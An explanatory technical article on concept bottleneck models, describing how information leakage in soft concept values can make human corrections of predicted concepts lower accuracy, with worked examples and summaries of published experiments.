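# Why correcting a concept can fail to fix a concept bottleneck model: the role of leakage

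## Concept bottleneck models, interventions and leakage

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes a decision in two stages. It first predicts a list of properties that people have words for, called concepts, from an input such as a photograph. It then computes its answer from those predictions alone. In a bird classifier, the concepts are attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the answer is the species. A person who notices a wrong attribute can correct it and have the model decide again. This should improve the decision, but sometimes it doesn't, and sometimes it makes a right decision wrong. Many researchers attribute such failures to leakage. They think the predicted value carried information beyond the attribute itself, and the correction erased that information. They disagree about whether to eliminate leakage or train models that can tolerate it.

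### The model and its standard dataset

Classifiers of this kind existed by 2009, for recognising faces and animals, but they fell behind networks that predict the answer directly from pixels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its present form. The method resizes one layer of an ordinary image network to have one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty for any gap between a unit's output and the annotated value of its concept. The network up to and including that layer is the concept encoder, g, which turns an input x into k concept values. The rest is the head, f, which turns those values into a decision, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The image can affect the decision only through those k numbers, hence "bottleneck". In the paper's bird model, the head is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept values.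 The paper's other example is a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), the standard dataset in this field, which has 11,788 images of 200 species. Each image originally had 312 yes-or-no attributes. The annotations are rough because each came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures are marked "black wings", every crow counts as black-winged. They then dropped the attributes that held for fewer than ten species, which left 112 in 28 groups, such as the group of all possible wing colours. After the vote, every image of a species has the same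 ground-truth values, whatever the photograph shows.

### What the head receives

For each concept, the encoder produces an unbounded score, the logit ℓ. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ), converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. A model with hard concepts rounds that probability to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. A model with soft concepts passes on a continuous value, either the probability or the logit itself. Logits of 4 and 8 are far apart, but both correspond to probabilities above 0.98. A head that takes logits can therefore easily separate two birds with these scores, while a head that takes probabilities receives almost identical values for them.

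The second design choice is how to train the two parts, and Koh and colleagues compared three schemes.

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts and the head separately learns to predict the label from their true values. During training the head receives only annotated values, and at test time it has to make do with the encoder's predictions.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the finished encoder's predictions.
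- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. The head receives predictions here too, but the task loss also reaches back into the encoder and can reshape the predictions to suit the head.

The weight λ controls the amount of reshaping. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, and as λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues fed the concept logits to the sequential and joint heads. Others, such as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), pass probabilities to the head in joint training.

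Papers often use one name for a combination of the two choices. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), the "hard" model uses rounded concepts and independent training, while the "soft" model uses probabilities and joint training. A difference between the two models could therefore come from either change.

### Correcting a concept

An intervention is a correction at test time. After the encoder predicts the k concept values for an image, someone picks a set S of concepts and replaces their predicted values with the true ones. The head then runs again on the mix of true and predicted values. The encoder does not run again, so correcting the wing colour does not change the predicted beak shape. Some models also pass extra, unlabelled values to the head through a residual channel. Under the formal definition in *Harmful Partial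 Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), an intervention leaves those values unchanged. An intervention is full when S contains every concept and partial otherwise. Partial interventions are more likely in practice, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all.

If the head takes probabilities as input, the true value can be entered directly as 0 or 1. This doesn't work for logits, because a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore take the logits that the encoder produces for that concept across the training data, and insert the 5th percentile when the concept is absent and the 95th when it is present. They call this rule ad hoc. The rarest attributes that survived their filter hold for ten species in 200, or roughly one photograph in twenty. For such an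 attribute, the 95th percentile lies near the border between the birds that have it and the birds that do not, so the inserted logit may only weakly indicate that the attribute is present.

On CUB they also intervene by group. They assume that a person asked about the wing will name its colour, which determines every wing-colour attribute at once. They replace a value only if the body part is visible in the picture. They simulate the person by taking the true values from the annotations, so the results assume an expert who makes no mistakes.

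The simulation also differs from a real user in which concepts it changes. Most benchmarks overwrite every concept in S, whether or not the prediction was wrong, while a person would more naturally change only the errors. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a user who sees that the model has predicted "dots" on a patch of unmarked skin and sets the concept to 0. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the term "lazy intervention" for changing only the concepts that the model misclassified.

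The two procedures give the same result with hard concepts, because replacing a correct 1 with a 1 changes nothing, but they differ with soft concepts. Suppose the encoder gives "black wing" a probability of 0.8 and the wing is black. A person checking the list would leave the value alone, whereas a benchmark that selects the concept would set it to 1.0 and so change the head's input. The encoders of Koh and colleagues got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, or fewer than four of the 112 on an average photograph. A full correction therefore repairs three or four errors and shifts more than a hundred values that were already on the correct side of 0.5. Any harm measured by a benchmark may come from those shifts as much as from the repairs.

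### The intervention curve

The intervention gain is a model's accuracy after an intervention minus its accuracy before. Because each model is compared only with itself, the gain alone is not enough to choose between models. A model that improves from 50% to 70% has twice the gain of one that improves from 75% to 85%, but it is still less accurate after the intervention.

The intervention curve plots accuracy against the number of concepts, or groups of concepts, set to their true values. It begins at the model's unaided accuracy and ends at its accuracy under full correction. Its shape in between depends on the order in which the concepts are corrected. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that halving the error on CUB takes 43 concepts in random order, but 12 when the concepts with the least certain predictions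 are corrected first. They also found that starting with the concepts the encoder had got most wrong worked exceptionally well, but this requires knowing the true values beforehand, which no user does.

Researchers expected accuracy to rise as more concepts were corrected, because the head decides from the concepts and a wrong concept is a likely source of a wrong decision. Shin and colleagues report that on CUB a single mispredicted concept is associated with a 25% increase in task error. Early results supported the expectation. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that supplying the true values of just two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The expectation has since become a criterion for models. Verghese and colleagues use "intervenability" for a model's capacity to gain accuracy steadily as more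 concepts take their true values.

However, this argument assumes that the head uses a concept value as a person would, only as the answer to a yes-or-no question. Koh and colleagues had already found an exception in one of their x-ray models, which was trained jointly with little weight on the concepts and made slightly larger errors when given the true concept values. The head can also predict the wrong species from a correct list of attributes, as *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) points out, and then correcting concepts will not help.

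### Leakage and incomplete concept sets

Leakage is information about the label or other concepts that a predicted concept value contains but the concept's true value does not. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the encoder tends to output 0.99 for the concept "black wings" for one species and 0.90 for the other. Both outputs round to 1, the correct value, but a head that receives the unrounded outputs can use the difference between them to classify the species.

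Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, isolated leakage using a small dataset of points on a plane, in four clusters stacked roughly one above another. The lower two clusters lack the concept and the upper two have it. The label alternates from cluster to cluster, so knowing whether a point has the concept doesn't help predict its label. An encoder for this concept learns a line between the lower and upper pairs, and its soft value depends on how far a point lies from that line. The soft value therefore carries information about the label, because points far below the line have one label and points just below it have the other, with the same alternation above. A simple classifier that copied the label of the nearest examples scored 49.5% with hard concepts, about chance, and 85.6% with soft concepts.

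Information theory makes the definition exact. Write C for the true value of a concept, Ĉ for its predicted value and Y for the label. The entropy H(Y) measures in bits how uncertain the label is, and H(Y|C) measures how much of that uncertainty remains for someone who knows C. The difference between the two, I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), is the mutual information, or how much C reveals about the label. A concept leaks information about the label when

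I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y),

that is, when the prediction reveals more about the label than the truth does. In the example of Lockhart and colleagues the right-hand side is zero by design, so everything that the soft value reveals about the label is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, applies this inequality to each concept separately. He pairs it with a second one for leakage between concepts, where the predicted value of one concept reveals more about another concept than its true value would.

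A concept set is incomplete when the true values of all its concepts together fail to determine the label. With C now standing for the whole set, this means

H(Y|C) > 0.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the rest of the body. No set of biopsy concepts will contain those facts, however accurately the encoder predicts each concept.

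The relationship between the two definitions is different for single concepts than for the whole set. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the predictions add about the label once all the true concept values are known. This quantity can never exceed H(Y|C), so it is zero if the concept set is complete. Even then, the prediction for a single concept can reveal more about the label than that concept's true value does. Parisini and colleagues trained models on two concepts where the label is "yes" if at least one of them is present, so the two true values fully determine the label. Yet in a jointly trained model with little weight on concept accuracy, the predicted value of the first concept followed the label more closely than it followed the concept. If the two concepts are independent and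 each is present half the time, the true value of the first provides about 0.31 of the label's 0.81 bits, while a prediction that tracks the label perfectly provides all 0.81.

The distinction between complete and incomplete concept sets matters for reading results on CUB. Shin and colleagues brought the error there to zero by setting every concept to its true value, so the usual 112 attributes form a complete set, partly because a majority vote gave each species a single fixed description. Leakage on that version of CUB can only move information among concepts that together already determine the species. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images annotated by dermatologists, the same full correction left an error of about 29%. To study incompleteness on CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga trains on only 22 concepts, and there a leaking value can give the head information about the species that no combination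 of true values would.

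## How the head comes to depend on values that a correction removes

Leakage is usually unintended. A head that receives soft concepts learns to use any differences in their values that help predict the label, and in joint training the encoder also learns to widen those differences. An intervention then overwrites values the head relies on.

In an invented example, a model must decide whether a photograph shows one particular species of bird. Its only concept, c, is "black wings", which half of the birds have. The species also has a red eye ring, u, which nobody has annotated. One bird in five has the ring, regardless of wing color, and a bird belongs to the species only if it has both features. The concept set is incomplete because c alone cannot determine the label.

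Suppose training produces an encoder with four possible outputs. For black-winged birds, it gives 0.95 if they have the ring and 0.65 if they don't. For other birds, it gives 0.35 with the ring and 0.05 without. The head outputs "yes" for any value above 0.8. All four encoder outputs round to the true value of c, and the model classifies every bird correctly.

### Why training favours such values

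The usual concept loss is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the concept is present and the encoder gives it probability p. The loss is 0.05 for an output of 0.95, 0.43 for an output of 0.65, and 3.00 for a confident mistake such as 0.05. The penalty for outputting 0.65 instead of 0.95 is therefore mild. Concept accuracy is the same for both outputs, because both round to 1.

The same gap affects the task loss far more. A head that receives only the wing colour can at best give each black-winged bird a 20% chance of belonging to the species, for an average task loss of 0.25. A head that can separate 0.95 from 0.65 can bring the loss close to zero. However, these values produce an average concept loss of 0.24, compared with zero for an ideal encoder that always outputs exactly 0 or 1. At λ = 1, where joint training counts the two losses equally, the total loss is barely lower than with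 the ideal encoder. At λ = 0.1, the concept loss adds only 0.024 to the total, while the task loss still falls by about 0.25.

The encoder can also signal the ring with a lower concept loss. If it gave 0.99 to black-winged birds with the ring, 0.90 to those without it, and 0.01 to all other birds, the average concept loss would be only 0.05. A head that responded steeply enough to the difference between 0.90 and 0.99 could still classify every bird correctly. The total loss is therefore lower with leakage than without it, even at λ = 1.

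*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. During joint training, the encoder can learn to give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for a cat, and the reverse for a dog. The head can then identify the animal by comparing the two probabilities. Joint training favors this small distortion because it adds little to the concept loss and greatly reduces the task loss, and a λ below 1 strengthens that incentive.

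Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced the effect on generated data. They drew three independent numbers for each case and labelled the case "yes" if at least two were positive. Their model had concepts for the signs of the first two numbers but not the third. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The highest AUC possible from the true values of the two signs is 0.875, and an ordinary network trained on those values reached it. The jointly trained concept model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing third sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where chance would give 0.5.

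They found a weaker form of the same mixing when the model had all three concepts. The values for one sign predicted the other signs with an AUC above 0.6, although the three signs were independent by construction. With a complete concept set, leakage reduces the task loss less, but it can still reduce it by making the head more confident in answers that are already right.

### Leakage without joint training

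Concept values can carry extra information even in sequential training, where the task loss cannot reshape them. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits. They removed every four and five from the data, trained an encoder for the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two probabilities. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values were constant and would allow only 50% accuracy, but the head reached 69% using the probabilities.

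This happens for the reason Lockhart and colleagues illustrated with their clusters of points. A soft value reflects distance from the encoder's border, and digits that look somewhat like a four lie nearer to it than digits that look nothing like one. Mahinpei and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between the "four" score and the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most. That direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The encoder had passed on part of the layout of the data, although it was never trained on the task. Meaningless concepts, defined by random cuts through the space of images, leaked in the same way, and they leaked more as their number grew.

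Lockhart and colleagues also reproduced the case in which every point lacks the concept. A simple classifier predicted the label with 98% accuracy from the encoder's soft values, but with 47% accuracy, about chance, from the rounded values.

The 0.35 in the bird example fits this origin better than the other one. A bird without black wings is never a member of the species, so joint training cannot reduce the task loss by raising the output for those with an eye ring. But if the ring happens to move an image towards the "black wings" side of the encoder's decision boundary, it raises the score of every bird that has one. The four outputs fit this pattern, since the ring adds about 2.3 to the logit whatever the colour of the wings.

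Sequential training doesn't reduce the encoder's accuracy, whereas joint training can make its concept predictions less accurate if that helps the head. Independent training keeps the head from learning to rely on leaked information, because a head trained only on zeros and ones cannot learn what 0.65 might mean as opposed to 0.95.

### What the correction does to the example

A benchmark now intervenes on every bird by replacing the encoder's output with the true value of c. The table shows the original head's decisions before and after the intervention, and the decisions of a second head trained on true values.

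| Black wings | Eye ring | Share of birds | Right answer | Encoder's output | Original head, before correction | Original head, after correction | Head trained on true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 10% | yes | 0.95 | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | 40% | no | 0.65 | no | **yes** | no |
| no | yes | 10% | no | 0.35 | no | no | no |
| no | no | 40% | no | 0.05 | no | no | no |
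| Accuracy | | | | | 100% | 60% | 90% |

After the correction, the original head receives a 1 for every black-winged bird. Since 1 is above the head's threshold of 0.8, the head answers "yes" for all of them and is wrong about the four in five that lack the ring. Accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, an intervention gain of −40 points, even though every value the benchmark inserted was correct.

The 40-point drop has two causes. The label contains 0.47 bits of information. The true value of c provides about 0.11 of those bits, while the encoder's output provides all of them. The correction removes the other 0.36 or so, and no head that receives only 0 or 1 can recover them. The best such a head can do is predict "no" for every bird, which is right 90% of the time. The lost information therefore accounts for 10 of the 40 points, the fall from 100% to 90%.

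The remaining fall, from 90% to 60%, occurs because the head misinterprets the corrected value. In training, the original head received values above 0.8 only for birds with both features, so it learned to treat a high value as a sign of the eye ring. A person who enters a 1 means only that the wings are black. Training the head on true values would recover these 30 points, but recovering the other 10 would require information about the ring from another source. Even the 90% accuracy is of little use, since a head that always answers "no" never identifies the species and doesn't use the concept.

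Accuracy would again be 60% if the head took logits and corrections followed the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues, which inserts the 95th percentile of the encoder's scores when a concept is present. In this example, the top tenth of the scores all belong to birds with both features, so the rule would insert the score of a ringed bird for every bird with black wings.

None of the concepts in the table was wrong, so a person who corrects only errors would have changed nothing and kept the 100%. But correcting a real error can also do harm. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.45 for the wings of another black-winged bird without the ring, in a dark photograph. This is a misprediction, because 0.45 rounds to "no black wings", but the head still correctly decides that the bird does not belong to the species, because 0.45 is below 0.8. When a user corrects the concept to 1, the head's decision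 becomes wrong.

How much accuracy falls still depends heavily on which procedure the evaluator simulates. If the encoder made this mistake on a tenth of the black-winged birds without the ring, correcting only the errors would lower accuracy from 100% to 96%, while overwriting every value would lower it to 60%, as before.

### Three routes to failure

The example showed that a true value can lead to a wrong decision through erasure or misreading. If the head has several inputs, the model can also fail through mismatch, when the corrected value no longer fits the uncorrected ones.

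Havasi and colleagues emphasise the erasure of leaked information. When someone sets "fur" to 1, everything that the encoder had expressed through the exact probability of "fur" disappears. How much harm this does depends on where else the information is available. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts as leakage any information about the label that reaches the head through a residual channel. An intervention does not change that channel, so this leaked information remains available. If such a channel recorded the eye ring, a head that had learned to combine it with the true wing colour could still classify every bird after the correction.

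A correction can cause errors in the head even when it removes no information. An encoder trained with very little concept supervision could learn a reversed code, with values near 0 for black wings and near 1 for other colours. A head trained alongside it would learn the same reversal, and the pair could work perfectly. Replacing the reversed values with the true ones would lose no information, but the head would then process black wings as another colour and other colours as black.

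Mismatch is easiest to see in the example of cats and dogs. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.95 for "fur" and 0.90 for "tail" when the animal is a cat, and 0.90 for "fur" and 0.95 for "tail" when it is a dog. The head predicts "cat" whenever the value for "fur" is higher. If a user confirms that a dog has fur, the value for "fur" rises from 0.90 to 1, which is above the 0.95 for "tail", so the head predicts "cat". If the user does this for every image, the head misclassifies every dog as a cat.

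The information needed for a right answer is still present at that point. The value for "tail" remains 0.90 for cats and 0.95 for dogs, and a head that had learned to expect corrected values for "fur" could tell the animals apart from "tail" alone. The head fails because it compares a corrected value with an uncorrected one. If the user then sets "tail" to 1 as well, both animals produce the same pair of values, which erases the information needed to tell them apart.

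The value that fails to fit may also belong to a residual channel. Verghese and colleagues prove that, in such a model, correcting a mispredicted concept can move the errors to other cases instead of removing them, because the head combines the new concept value with unchanged residual values. Their proof shows that correction can raise the average loss by any amount, even when the encoder's chance of mispredicting a concept is arbitrarily small.

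### What happens as the concept weight falls

Parisini and colleagues used a task with two concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least one concept is present. The two concepts determine the label, so a failure after full correction could not come from an incomplete concept set. They compared a hard model with two soft models, whose concept weights λ were 1 and 0.01. The values for the first concept came to follow the label only in the soft model with λ = 0.01.

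This is unsurprising given the loss. Suppose only the second concept is present and the answer is "yes". If the encoder also raises the value of the first concept, the head becomes more confident in that answer. Raising that value from 0.05 to 0.95 reverses its meaning and adds about 2.9 to the concept loss. At λ = 1 this is a heavy penalty, but at λ = 0.01 it adds only 0.03 to the total loss, which a small gain in confidence can offset.

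In the extreme case, both values would copy the label, so the head would receive either two high values or two low ones during training. Correcting both values for a case with only one concept present would give the head a 0 and a 1, a combination absent from its training. If the head weighted both inputs equally and its decision boundary lay halfway between the two familiar pairs, the corrected input would fall exactly on the boundary, even though the head had classified the case correctly before the correction.

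If a head depends on a code specific to its own encoder, it should also fail when it receives concept values from a different encoder. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) used this as a test in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained five models on the same concepts from different random starting points, using joint training and passing probabilities to a linear head. They then combined each encoder with the heads of the other four models, which gave 20 mismatched pairs.

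On the bird photographs of CUB, with λ = 1, the exchange barely changed accuracy, which averaged 70.7% for the original pairs and 70.2% for the mismatched ones. One of the five encoders was weaker than the rest and scored about 67% with every head, including its own, so accuracy depended on the quality of the encoder rather than on whether it had trained with the head. A full correction, which gave the heads the true annotated values in place of predictions, raised accuracy by almost 29 points to 99.5%.

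The same authors then lowered λ on an artificial dataset. Each picture contains a single shape, which the model describes with ten concepts covering shape, colour, size and position. The task is to sort the pictures into five classes by shape and colour, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

| Concept weight λ | Head with its own encoder | Head with another model's encoder | Head with true values | Concepts predicted correctly |
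|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 33.8% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 51.6% |

The column for true values gives the result of a full correction. At λ = 0.01, that correction turns a nearly perfect model into one that barely beats guessing, even though all three models look excellent in the first column. Results for the mismatched pairs varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 24 points at both lower weights. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez suggest this happens because the ten concept positions take on different meanings in each training run, so a few encoders and heads match by chance.

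The collapse is more extreme than anything in the invented bird task, where every concept rounded to its true value. Each picture has exactly four of the ten concepts, so an encoder that marked every concept absent would be 60% accurate, and the encoders trained at the two lower weights did worse than that. A user who compared their concept lists with the pictures would quickly notice a problem, but the same check would not reveal leakage through the exact probabilities of a model whose concepts were accurate. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that joint training can produce a private code, but weaker evidence about models with good concept accuracy.

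The success on CUB also doesn't prove that those models were free of leakage. Exchanging heads reveals leakage only when the encoders encode the leaked information differently. If several encoders leak in the same way, because the layout of the images shapes their scores similarly, a head can use the leaked information from any of them and work just as well after the exchange. The digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues suggests that this could happen, since its extra information came from the data and did not depend on any particular head. The 99.5% on true values is more direct evidence that these heads respond correctly to full corrections.

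Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried to prevent private codes by training one encoder with five heads at once. In each training step, every head loses a different random set of concept values, a fifth of them on average, so that the heads don't all learn the same solution. The encoder then gains little from a distortion that only one head can use. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy on true values from 33.8% to 48.2%, and adding a penalty for relying on badly predicted concepts raised it to 55.7%. At λ = 0.01, the two methods reached only 29.2% and 31.4%. Several heads can still learn a shared code that differs from the human meaning of the concepts, and when the concept loss has so little weight, nothing else in training corrects the difference.

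## The case that leakage should be removed

A person who corrects a concept supplies one fact, and the correction works as intended only if the head uses the new value as that fact and nothing else. In the invented bird task, anyone who entered a 1 for "black wings" also unknowingly indicated an eye ring they might not have seen. Researchers who want to remove leakage object to this mismatch between what the person means and how the head uses the value. A fall in accuracy can reveal the mismatch, but a model can also reach the right answer after a correction while using the corrected value in a way the person would reject.

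Parisini and colleagues use their model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy as an example. No biopsy concept records whether the cancer has spread, but training can lead the encoder to encode signs of metastases (secondary tumours) in the value of another concept, such as tumour grade. Grade describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. Two patients with the same high grade might then get values of 0.90 and 0.97, and different recommendations. A clinician reading the concept list would see a high grade in both cases and no mention of metastases, so she couldn't check the reasoning. If she corrects an incorrect grade, she also overwrites the information about metastases, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to grade.

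In this hypothetical case, the hidden information raises task accuracy without changing concept accuracy, which is why high accuracy doesn't reassure these researchers.

### Early evidence of leakage

Two papers from 2021 showed that concept models leak, but neither included an intervention experiment. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the two datasets of Koh and colleagues. On 36,369 knee x-rays, they trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts, so a single number passed from the encoder to the head. They then compared each model's error in predicting the arthritis grade with that of a head given the concept's true value.

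Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Concept values from independently or sequentially trained models gave similar errors. Values from jointly trained models gave errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, although λ was 1, and using all ten concepts lowered the joint error only to 0.42. For one concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the jointly trained value, so a number labeled as one clinical finding predicted the grade almost as well as all ten jointly trained values together.

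Margeloiu and colleagues present this as a test of leakage, but one of their comparisons also shows what happens when every concept the model uses is corrected. The independent model and the model given true values share the same head, so the difference between their errors is the effect of replacing predicted concepts with true ones. With all ten concepts, the error falls from 0.44 to 0.16. With a single concept, it rises slightly for six of the ten concepts and falls for only two. The x-ray concepts are graded, not yes-or-no, so a prediction between two grades may carry a little information that the annotated grade lacks. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only scheme under which these models work as intended, but their figures suggest that even it doesn't guarantee that correction will reduce the error when the concept set is very incomplete.

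For interventions themselves, they reproduced a plot from Koh and colleagues. In the text, they take it as evidence that joint and sequential models respond worse to corrections than independent ones, but in the caption they state the reverse.

One test on the bird photographs examined whether the head relies on the same concepts when it receives predictions as when it receives true values. The test used Integrated Gradients, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and measured agreement by R², where 1 means a perfect match. Agreement with the true-value model was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. The joint model had a λ of only 0.01, so its low score may not hold for models with stronger concept supervision.

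Mahinpei and colleagues showed that several natural remedies fail to stop leakage. Sequential training failed in their digit experiment. In the task with three signs, they took the model that had labels for only two and added an unlabelled third value to hold the missing information. The third value did not learn to represent the missing sign. Its AUC for that sign averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs. The two labelled values still predicted the missing sign with AUCs just under 0.7, compared with about 0.75 before the third value was added.

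Another remedy was concept whitening, which removes correlations between the values inside a network. The test task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was below four, with "is a 1" and "is a 2" as labelled concepts and "is a 3" left out. After whitening, each of the three concepts could still be predicted from any of the supposedly separate parts of the network. Removing correlation doesn't make two quantities independent. For example, a number drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though it completely determines the square.

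Another of their experiments shows why task accuracy is a poor guide to whether the concepts matter. Each point in an artificial dataset had one of three concepts, and knowing the true concept allowed 74.5% accuracy on the label. A sequentially trained head scored 95.9% from the encoder's raw outputs and 89.5% when a sigmoid restricted those outputs to the range from 0 to 1. The concepts and the task were the same in both cases, but the change in the form of the encoder's output changed how much extra information the head could use.

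### Accurate models that fail after correction

These results showed that leakage occurs, but not how it affects corrections. In Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's head-swapping experiment, the models that failed after a full correction also had poor concept accuracy. Parisini and colleagues looked for failures in models that predicted concepts accurately.

The intervention score measures failure as the accuracy of a head trained on true concept values minus the accuracy of the tested model after a full correction. A score of zero means the model predicts from true values as accurately as a head trained on them. A successfully trained hard model scores zero by construction. In the invented bird task, the score would be 90% − 60% = 30 points, which includes the accuracy lost because the head misreads the true value, but not the accuracy lost because the correction erased information.

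They then picked pairs of models with almost identical accuracy. The most striking pair worked on 3dshapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes with an object in a coloured room. Both models passed probabilities to the head and differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. Both predicted essentially every concept and label correctly. The intervention score was 0 for the model with λ = 0.1 and 67.4 points for the model with λ = 0.01. A head trained on true values is perfect on this task, so the λ = 0.01 model's accuracy must have dropped from 100% to about 33% when every concept took its true value.

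Two more pairs of models show the same thing on a smaller scale. On a version of the three-signs task, a model with probabilities and one with logits both had about 99% task accuracy, but the logit model's intervention score was 30.1 points. On images of simple flat shapes, two logit models both had 96.5% task accuracy, but the score was 0 with λ at 5 and 13.9 points with λ at 0.5. Parisini and colleagues selected the pairs to make this contrast, so the pairs show that the usual accuracy figures can completely fail to reveal the problem, but not how often this happens.

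Whether these failures count as leakage depends on the definition. In all three tasks, the true concepts fully determine the label. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best that true concepts allow, so leakage is zero here. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues is also zero, because it counts only what predictions add once all the true values are known. The models do leak under the definition of Parisini and colleagues, which is applied to each concept separately. The corrected values still contained everything needed for the right answer, so the heads failed because they mapped those values to the wrong labels.

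### How well leakage predicts the failure

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage and give each a score. Concepts-task leakage is extra information about the label in a concept's predicted value. For one concept, the score is

max(0, [I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y)] / H(Y)),

the share of the label's uncertainty that the prediction removes beyond what the truth removes. In the bird task, that is 0.36 of 0.47 bits, or about 0.77. Interconcept leakage is the same kind of excess between two concepts: their predicted values reveal more about each other than their true values do. Both scores are averages over the concept set, and both stay close to zero for hard models.

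To test the scores, they trained at least 60 models on each of eight datasets, varying λ widely and giving the head either probabilities or logits. They then correlated each leakage score with the intervention score. A correlation of 1 would mean the leakage score tracks the intervention score perfectly. For comparison, they used the Oracle Impurity Score, an earlier measure that trains small networks to predict each concept's true value from the predicted values of the others.

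| Dataset | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three signs, weakly correlated | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three signs, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
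| CUB birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The concepts-task leakage score outperformed the earlier measure on all eight datasets. The interconcept leakage score did so on only five, although Parisini and colleagues write that both scores outperform it throughout. The gap was widest on the two sets of real photographs, where the earlier measure was weak on birds and useless on skin lesions.

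A correlation of 0.84 means that leakage accounts for about 70% of the variation in the intervention score, and one of 0.49 for only about a quarter. The lowest correlation comes from the one medical dataset, where the task is to tell benign from malignant lesions, so the link is weakest in the kind of setting that motivates the argument. Much of the variation between these models came from changing λ. A low λ increases leakage, but it can also make the concept predictions inaccurate or push the encoder towards a private code, so some of the correlation may reflect weak concept training in general.

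### What a correction test can reveal

If leakage spoils corrections, making corrections might serve as a partial test for leakage. Parisini and colleagues describe poor intervention performance as a sign of leakage with "perfect specificity" but "poor sensitivity". In their view, a model that responds badly when given true concept values must be leaking, but one that responds well may be leaking too.

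The argument for specificity is that true values can hurt only a head that relies on something they don't contain. The intervention score strengthens this argument by subtracting the errors that a head trained on true values would also make, so the model isn't penalized for an unsuitable type of head. This is still a strong claim, because a head might handle true values badly for other reasons.

The low sensitivity is easier to accept, because accuracy changes only when the final decision changes. If a correction removes leaked information about the species but the remaining attributes still identify the right bird, accuracy stays the same and the leakage goes unnoticed. A correction test also can't show which concept is at fault, whereas leakage scores for individual concepts can help users see which ones are risky to change.

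Some models improve after corrections because of leakage. For each concept in an image, a concept embedding model produces two vectors (lists of numbers), one for "present" and one for "absent". Instead of a single value, it gives the head a mix of the two, weighted by the concept's predicted probability. A correction replaces the mix with the vector for the true answer. These models are usually trained with some concepts corrected at random, so the encoder can lower the task loss by putting more information about the label into whichever vector the true answer will select. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and detected it in a version of the three-signs task and in CUB, two of the five datasets they checked.

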